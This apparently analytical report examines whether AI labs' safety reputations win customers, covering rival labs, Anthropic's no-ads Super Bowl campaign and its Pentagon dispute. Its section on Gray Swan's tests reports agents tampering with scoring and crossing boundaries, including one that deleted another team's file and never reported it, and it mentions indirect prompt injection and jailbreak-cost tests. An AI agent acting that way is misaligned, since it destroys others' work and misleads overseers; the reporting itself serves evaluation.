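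Those 35 seconds start when the order is given, not when the model misbehaves. Under the rules it described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If those limits still apply, a problem that doesn't trigger the automatic stop could continue for about an hour before anyone gives the order.

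At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than any of these procedures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the two men as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, a statement Anthropic could also have made.

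### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The largest technology companies talk about responsibility more than catastrophe. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", and it has had a Frontier Safety Framework for severe risks since 2024. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to work on weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 but continued to call its approach responsible.

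Microsoft markets responsible AI as a form of compliance. In 2022 it published its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements for AI products. It sells AI to companies that already trust it with their email and documents. In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, added a larger ambition, "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft gained most from large companies' preference for established suppliers. It would probably benefit from that preference even without Suleyman's essay.

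Meta argued for several years that open models were safer. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would let more people inspect it and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

None of these three companies depends on a safety brand the way Anthropic does, because their customers have other reasons to deal with them. They are therefore poor tests of whether a safety brand pays. If Google wins a bank's business, its existing cloud contract with the bank is a more likely reason than its mission statement.

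### Safe Superintelligence and the open labs

Safe Superintelligence has built its brand entirely around safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, and they announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said that having no other products would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within three months, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it still had no product, but investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion.

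Investors had no sales to judge, so they were paying for the founders and their plan. Sutskever was one of the best-known researchers in the field, and investors might have backed him whatever he called the company. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also raised money before releasing a product, taking in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025. It emphasized catastrophic risk much less. The difference between the two valuations could reflect Sutskever's safety brand, his scientific reputation or investors' mood at the time.

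Other labs offer customers control. Mistral, a French company, sells European customers independence from American suppliers and publishes the weights of many of its models. The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also release weights, so customers can run the models on their own machines. A hospital that runs a model itself doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, which eases some of the data-protection worries that Anthropic's reputation for security addresses.

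But a customer who hosts a model also has to protect it. Kolter, who has a role at OpenAI and co-founded the security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that such customers want models to be reasonably aligned by default, according to a translation in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan tested models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The attacks had a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

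### SpaceXAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, partly out of fear of what AI might do, and he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He started xAI that same year. He complained that other labs' caution had made their models dishonest. In December 2022 he had written, "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." He promised a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, and reasoned that a system trying to understand the universe would not destroy humans because it would find them interesting.

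Musk had a theory of safety, but xAI marketed its model, Grok, on its lack of restraint. This pitch depended on customers finding other labs' models prim. In its November 2023 launch announcement, xAI said Grok had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected.

Grok's safety record has been poor. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company launched Grok 4 the next day without a system card, and apologised for the posts later that week. It published the card in August. In January 2026 regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026.

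Outside testers have also found Grok's defences weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no general method that worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

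Businesses kept buying from SpaceXAI. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's payment records paid the company, up 2.2 points from September. If Ramp's sample is about 70,000, that is roughly 1,500 more businesses. Anthropic gained 1.1 points over the same month, and OpenAI gained none. Kharazian called SpaceXAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and thought it could become the next Anthropic.

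Kharazian's reasons were unrelated to safety. SpaceXAI had done well in coding, as Anthropic had with Claude Code. Its popular agent, Grokbot, was bringing it attention and business customers, and it had an immense advantage in computing power. Investors had marked SpaceXAI down after the Democrats' victories in the November elections because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration, but Kharazian saw no evidence that businesses would leave over politics.

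SpaceXAI was still a small supplier, with an adoption share of 6.3%, about a seventh of Anthropic's and close to the 7% Anthropic had in March 2025. Adoption share doesn't measure how much customers spent. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only one percentage point in October, so much of SpaceXAI's gain probably came from businesses that already paid another AI company and could add Grok for one task without trusting it with everything.

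### The Gray Swan comparison

Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests on December 1, 2026. In one test, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each of 20 models worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the task's purpose, or crossed a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported the deletion.

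| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Grok's rate was about twelve times that of Claude Fable 5.2 and more than sixty times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Buyers who don't worry about human extinction can still care about these results, because they don't want an agent that deletes a colleague's files.

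The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% average as Fable 5.2, and Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, which only just excludes Astra's 0.8%. The order was reversed in an earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used older models and a different kind of task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models broke the rules of hacking exercises in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Each model had 475 runs, which gives a margin of about three points either way, so the smallest gap between Claude and an OpenAI model could be chance.

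Gray Swan has a conflict of interest too. Kolter's website lists him as a co-founder of Gray Swan and chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee, and OpenAI came first in Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it publishes the results for each model and environment. Its ranking of OpenAI above Anthropic still needs outside confirmation. Grok's poor result already has some, because FAR.AI had found in July that Grok's safeguards were easy to break, though it tested resistance to misuse, not cheating.

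The table also shows why a model shouldn't be judged by its maker. Google's two models are nearly 55 points apart, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Fable 5.2. A customer who picked Google because it talks about responsibility could have ended up with the worst-scoring model of the six.

### What SpaceXAI's growth can prove

SpaceXAI's rise shows that a lab doesn't need a safety brand to sell to businesses. It grew quickly even though its brand mocked caution and buyers could look up its safety record. OpenAI's history also supports this, since most of its commercial growth came after its leaders had moved from non-profit restraint to products.

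SpaceXAI's growth is still consistent with a weaker claim, that a safety brand wins some customers who would otherwise go elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of businesses would never buy from a company with SpaceXAI's record. Three-quarters would remain, and at 6.3% SpaceXAI has reached only a small part of them. Its growth so far would look much the same whether half of businesses refused to deal with it or none did. The effect would show only later, if SpaceXAI stalled well below its rivals, or if it did unusually badly among banks and hospitals even though its products were as good as its rivals'.

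October's growth also doesn't show that businesses knew about Grok's cheating and bought it anyway, because Gray Swan published its results a month later. Ramp's figures for the following months will be a better test, particularly if SpaceXAI keeps its prices and models the same, which is unlikely.

### When rivals make the same promises

Anthropic's published safety policies no longer set it apart. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across the labs' documents, including conditions for halting development, though METR, an independent evaluator, stresses that each policy differs. Even xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025. The law now requires some of this disclosure. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code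 of practice for general-purpose AI. A customer learns little from Anthropic having a document that the law requires of every lab.

The details can still differ, and not always in Anthropic's favour. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight labs' tests for dangerous abilities and noted that Anthropic concentrated on biological risks and did not test for chemical ones.

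Outside test results can also weaken a brand, because they give buyers better evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks that a lab with a safety brand has an 80% chance of selling a well-behaved agent, and a lab without one has a 40% chance. An outside test passes 90% of well-behaved agents and 20% of badly behaved ones. If both labs pass, the buyer should raise the first estimate to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95%, and the second, by the same calculation, to 75%. The brand's advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 20. If the branded lab fails and the other passes, the estimates become about 33% for the branded lab and 75% for its rival.

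The newest Claude and GPT models both did well on Gray Swan's cheating test, so a safety brand should now count for less in a choice between Anthropic and OpenAI. It could still matter when a new model comes out, which happens every few months, because until somebody tests that model, a buyer has only the company's reputation and earlier results to go on. But reputation is a useful guide only if a company's models are similar to one another, and the gaps among Google's models and among Anthropic's suggest that they often aren't.

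Dubach expects the premium Anthropic earned from safety between 2021 and 2023 to shrink, because investors were then comparing Anthropic with a world that had no safety-focused lab at the frontier. Dubach proposes checking whether safety practices spread between labs faster than capabilities do, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. OpenAI's changes since August are evidence against that judgment, although a break-in by its own agents explains them more directly than Anthropic's example does.

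Rivals that match Anthropic's safeguards advance its mission, even if it loses customers to them. Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start its own "race to the top". Public scores could produce that race without any lab having a safety brand, if buyers read the scores and SpaceXAI or Google loses some sales over a bad one.

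## Anthropic's advertising to consumers and the promise of no ads in Claude

In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl commercials, which mocked advertising in AI chatbots. The campaign is a useful test of whether consumers respond to an AI company that markets itself as trustworthy, because it had a fixed date and outside firms were already estimating Claude's downloads and visits.

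### The films and the written promise

Anthropic released four ads on February 4 under the title "A Time and a Place", two of them meant for the Super Bowl that Sunday, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In each, someone confides in an AI assistant, played by a human actor, and the assistant interrupts the conversation to promote a fictional product. A young man who wants to get fit is offered insoles that will make him look taller. Another, who wants to get on better with his mother, is offered a dating site. RTTNews reports the campaign's main line as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

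Anthropic made the promise in *Claude is a space to think*. Users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers would not influence Claude's answers or place products in them. Anthropic argued that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and it gave the example of a user who can't sleep. Ads would give the assistant a reason to look for a sale as well as the cause. Even separate, labelled ads would reward a company for keeping people talking longer than they need to.

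Most of this could have come from any subscription business, but one argument, which did not appear in the films, drew on Anthropic's safety work. The company wrote that researchers still don't fully understand how models turn the goals they are given into behaviour, so building advertising into a model could have unpredictable results.

Anthropic said it would explain why if it had to revisit its no-ads approach, and EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* took this to leave room for ads later. Anthropic also plans to let Claude make purchases for users who ask it to. It did not say whether it would take a commission on them. A commission would bring back some of the incentive it objected to in advertising.

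### OpenAI's reply

Altman wrote that the films had made him laugh but were "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads the way they showed. He was right about the format, since the films put the sales pitch inside the answer, while OpenAI had promised that ads would be "always separate and clearly labeled" and would not affect ChatGPT's answers, according to The Verge Today (2026). Only logged-in users of the free version or the cheap Go subscription would see the ads.

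But OpenAI did plan to choose ads based on what people told ChatGPT. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* quotes its plan to show products relevant to "your current conversation". Someone who asked about a difficult mother could therefore see an ad chosen because of that question, though it would appear below the answer. Anthropic's films exaggerated how OpenAI's ads would look, but the worry about intimate conversations was fair.

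Altman also complained that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". This was also an exaggeration, since Claude has a free version, but advertising can pay for a more generous free service than Anthropic offers. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, added, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." The marketing professor Scott Galloway told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI could not easily rebut the attack because it had already signalled a move towards advertising. Fortune took Altman's long response as a sign that the ad had worked. The response gave the ad more publicity, but that doesn't show whether consumers cared.

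### What followed the game

Most of the numbers come from two firms. The bank BNP Paribas analysed visits and daily users. CNBC reported its figures, and EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* repeats them. Appfigures, which estimates app downloads, supplied the US figures in ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* and published a longer series in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026).

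| Firm | Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | Visits to the site | Before and after the game | +6.5% |
| BNP Paribas | Daily active users | Before and after the game | +11% |
| Appfigures | US downloads per day | Three days before the game; Sunday to Tuesday | 37,400 to 49,200 (+32%) |
| Appfigures | US App Store rank | Before and after the game | No. 41 to No. 7 |
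| Appfigures | Total downloads per day | Mid-January; February 17 | 62,000 to 225,000 (3.6 times) |

Claude's jump of 34 places in the App Store sounds more impressive than the accompanying 32% rise in downloads, which amounted to about 35,000 extra US downloads over three days. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* puts the Super Bowl's US audience at 125 million, or about one extra download for every 3,500 viewers.

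Rivals' daily users grew less after the game, by 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, although OpenAI and Google had advertised too. Ariel found that downloads of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had all fallen between mid-January and the week that began with the game, while Claude's had risen 211%. Ariel concluded that the Super Bowl effect was "entirely Claude's". The comparison rules out a general surge of interest in chatbots as the cause, but other news about Claude may have contributed.

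Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, three days before the game, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17, the day downloads peaked. Ariel mentions neither model and attributes the late peak to word of mouth and press coverage.

The timing of the rise helps to separate these causes. Daily downloads had already risen from 62,000 to 116,000 when Anthropic began teasing the campaign in early February. They passed 170,000 on the day of the game and reached 225,000 nine days later. Each step added about 54,000, so only a third of the rise came between the teasers and the game. The campaign may also have caused the first third, but the last third is hard to divide between continuing publicity from the ad and the new Sonnet.

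Appfigures' US comparison is better evidence of the broadcast's effect. Its three baseline days began with the release of Opus 4.6, so any early rush to try that model should have raised the baseline as well as the result. Its later days ended a week before Sonnet 4.6 was released. But the films had been online since February 4, so the baseline also included some of their effect. The 32% increase is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the broadcast added in the US, and probably too low for the whole campaign.

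It also suggests that much of the larger surge happened outside the US. If Ariel's totals are worldwide, as their size implies, the US gain of about 12,000 downloads a day is only about a fifth of the rise of 54,000 up to game day. That fraction is rough because the two baselines are a few days apart. Relatively few people outside the US watch the Super Bowl, but a new model is news everywhere, so the release may explain more of the growth abroad than the ad does.

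It is unknown how long the ad's effect would have lasted. Almost two weeks after the game, Ariel found that downloads had stayed above 200,000 a day since the peak. By March 2, Claude was first in the App Store amid Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026), and the ad's effect can't be isolated after that.

### What other campaigns promised

Anthropic had tried a gentler version of the same pitch before. According to Fortune (2026), its earlier billboards alluded to the turmoil at OpenAI after the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and presented Anthropic as calmer and more deliberate than its competitors. In September 2025 it launched "Keep thinking", its first large brand campaign. The campaign presented Claude as a partner for people with hard problems, flattered its audience's intelligence, and contained almost nothing about danger.

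OpenAI's safety messages to consumers have mostly concerned children. In September 2025, weeks after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, Altman wrote that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. These announcements and product features responded to a specific accusation. Altman said OpenAI's Super Bowl commercial, by contrast, was about "builders, and how anyone can now build anything".

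| Claim | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Implied by the Super Bowl films, whose characters confide in a chatbot; explicit in Anthropic's written promise not to sell users' data to advertisers |
| Freedom from advertising | The main message of the Super Bowl films |
| Reliability | Suggested by the billboards' calm tone and by "Keep thinking" |
| Protection of children | OpenAI's parental controls and its announcements about teenagers |
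| Catastrophic risk | None of these campaigns |

In its best-known advertising, Anthropic does not mention the danger it was founded to address. This makes commercial sense, because a company can easily promise to spare people something they already dislike, as Apple did when it sold phones on privacy, but advertising precautions against catastrophe would remind customers that the product might cause one. Consumers who know Anthropic only from these campaigns might think of it as a company that dislikes ads.

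A US judge has let part of a lawsuit proceed over Anthropic's promise that Claude Max, an expensive subscription, offers "5x or 20x more usage", according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The judge dismissed other claims and did not decide whether Anthropic misled anyone. Subscribers can check a usage limit for themselves, which they can't do with a claim about safety.

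### Public worry and a small audience

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. If people acted on these answers when they chose a chatbot, the company most associated with caution should have had a large consumer following.

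Claude remained far behind ChatGPT among consumers despite the advertising. EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini, according to *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", as *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports. Claude's downloads rose in February, but were still on pace for only about 5 million that month, compared with ChatGPT's 56 million in January.

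The gap between worry and behaviour also appears in attitudes to advertising. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a poll of 409 people who used AI to find answers. They disliked ads that were hard to tell from information and didn't want companies to use their personal data without permission, yet 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. Forrester drew the respondents from its own consumer panel, so they may not represent the public, and people are poor judges of what will annoy them later. Still, the result is consistent with ChatGPT's lead, since most of its users may dislike ads but not enough to leave.

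Neither set of polls measures trust in a particular company. The nearest evidence comes from Meltwater, a social media tracking firm, which found more positive sentiment about Anthropic's Super Bowl ads than about OpenAI's. Forrester attributed this to humour that consumers liked, while comments on OpenAI's ad criticised its plans for advertising. People who enjoyed a joke mocking ChatGPT may not have come to trust Claude. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask the same people before and after the game which AI company they trusted, and why.

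The new users also brought in little revenue at first. Ariel estimated that revenue from the app, after the app stores' cut, rose from $270,000 a day to $545,000 at its peak. Revenue doubled while downloads more than tripled, so the new users were initially spending less than earlier ones. At an extra $275,000 a day, Anthropic would have needed about a month to earn back $8 million, the typical price of 30 seconds of airtime in that game. The gain was roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's total revenue, which averaged about $53 million a day that quarter. The app estimates leave out subscriptions bought on the web and any effect on executives who saw the ad at home and bought Claude for their companies. Those executives may have been the more valuable audience.

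### What the promise costs

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, has never sold an advertisement, and that its October 2026 stock-market filing gave no sign of a plan to start. By a rough calculation, it was giving up little revenue. Of the roughly 310 million internet users in the US, 5.4% is nearly 17 million people. If ads brought in $20 a year from each, Anthropic would be forgoing about $335 million a year, or 1% of its annual revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion. At $200 each, a little less than Facebook earned per user in the US and Canada in 2023, the total would be $3.3 billion, or about 10%.

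The true figure for the US is probably near the low end, since a new advertising business would take years to match Facebook's and subscribers might never see ads. The calculation omits users abroad, however. At the same rates and EMARKETER's 30% for weekly use, ChatGPT's 93 million US users would be worth between $1.9 billion and $19 billion a year. OpenAI would therefore give up far more advertising revenue than Anthropic by making the same promise.

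That difference makes Anthropic's promise believable, because keeping it costs the company little. For the same reason, the promise is weak as a costly signal of Anthropic's character. An Anthropic that cared nothing for its users would have given up the same small sum and gained the same publicity. The promise mainly distinguishes a company that sells to businesses from one with a vast free audience.

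The campaign made breaking the promise more damaging for Anthropic. Anthropic told a Super Bowl audience that ads would never come to Claude, so it would face ridicule if it introduced them, and OpenAI would surely replay the films. The campaign also added to Anthropic's computing bill, because each free user it attracted consumes computing without bringing in advertising revenue.

Pressure on Anthropic to accept ads may grow. Rijo puts its computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more, and Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that such commitments and the stock offering could test its refusal as advertisers become more interested in Claude's audience. Anthropic also buys advertising, and projections put its spending for 2026 above $1 billion, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Orçamento publicitário da Anthropic dispara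 pré-IPO* (2026). If that spending brings Claude a free audience close to the size of ChatGPT's, keeping the promise will cost Anthropic billions of dollars a year.

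## The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, which put far more revenue at risk than its promise to keep ads out of Claude. The government stopped doing business with the company. OpenAI announced its own military agreement the same day, and by the following Monday Claude was first in the App Store. Few other episodes show so directly whether customers reward a lab for keeping an expensive safety commitment.

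### From contract to designation

Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

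That autumn the department wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that current models were too unreliable for them. He objected to the surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent such surveillance.

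On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second. Amodei refused on February 26.

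The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts. Talks were still under way that morning, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo two days earlier, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

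### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two procurement laws, each with its own route to judicial review.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
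| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | A longer list that includes "manipulate" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | Against Anthropic by 2–1, September 25 |

The government's argument began with Michael's memo, in which he wrote that a model is a black box and that the company that trains it could disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

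The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case in more general terms. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it denies that a supplier may become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious even for people who share Anthropic's fears, since few of them would want every arms supplier to choose which lawful missions its products are used for.

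Anthropic responded that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military installs it, and that the department can test each new version before using it. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, and Judge Rita Lin agreed in August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was about "trust", and it had tied its distrust to what Anthropic said in the press. Lin also thought that if the government had really feared sabotage, it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic or later discussed working with it on its powerful Mythos model.

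The appeals court read the broader 2018 law differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can count as a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each of them in training. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

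The majority's technical point is sound, but it applies to every lab. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. OpenAI's models are no more transparent. Anthropic differed from other labs in its refusal, or in how it publicised the refusal.

How much the safety brand hurt Anthropic depends on whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the government. Hegseth accused the company in a post of "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in a memo that it had used the talks for its "own public relations". If Lin is right that publicity brought on the penalties, Anthropic might have lost only its military contracts by refusing quietly, and its other losses came from the brand. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic would have been penalized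 for the refusal alone.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

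### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI says it obtained what Anthropic could not. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

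The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to existing restrictions. The original limits on surveillance also followed existing law, which left the gap Amodei had described. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the safeguards would hold.

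On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording for its contract with the department. It prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data, and the department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "deliberate" leaves room for data that the military collects incidentally. Still, within a week of Amodei's statement, the department had accepted a limit on purchased data in OpenAI's contract. This gives some support to Anthropic's "race to the top" idea, although public criticism put at least as much pressure on OpenAI as Anthropic's example did.

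OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs its models in the cloud, keeps cleared engineers involved and can update the filters that check how the military uses them. This gives OpenAI more ongoing control over its system than Anthropic had over Claude, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. That choice suggests the department cared mostly about whether a supplier would accept its authority, and less about whether the supplier could interfere.

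### What the refusal cost

The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The penalties put much more revenue at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the figures that three executives gave in court filings in March.

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives reported |
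|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | More than $500 million a year | Could shrink or disappear |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| Future sales through a partner that dropped Claude for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million | Lost |
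| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |
| Total 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" | Possible reduction |

More than 100 enterprise customers had also contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. In early March the analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that enterprises would put "pencils down" on Claude projects.

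The effects on individual private customers and partners in the table total about $300 million if none overlap, or roughly 1.6% of a year's revenue at the pace of early 2026. Most of that amount was delayed or in doubt, not lost, and the executives had a reason to emphasise the damage because they were asking for emergency protection. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation on April 8, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

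Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in the second quarter. The executives' forecast of lost billions assumed that the government's measures would stand, but Lin blocked the broadest of them on March 26, after four weeks. The administration responded by removing the labels and letting government employees and contractors continue using Claude (WTOP, 2026). Anthropic's growth shows that the company survived a month of the full ban and a longer period of uncertainty, but not that the forecast was wrong.

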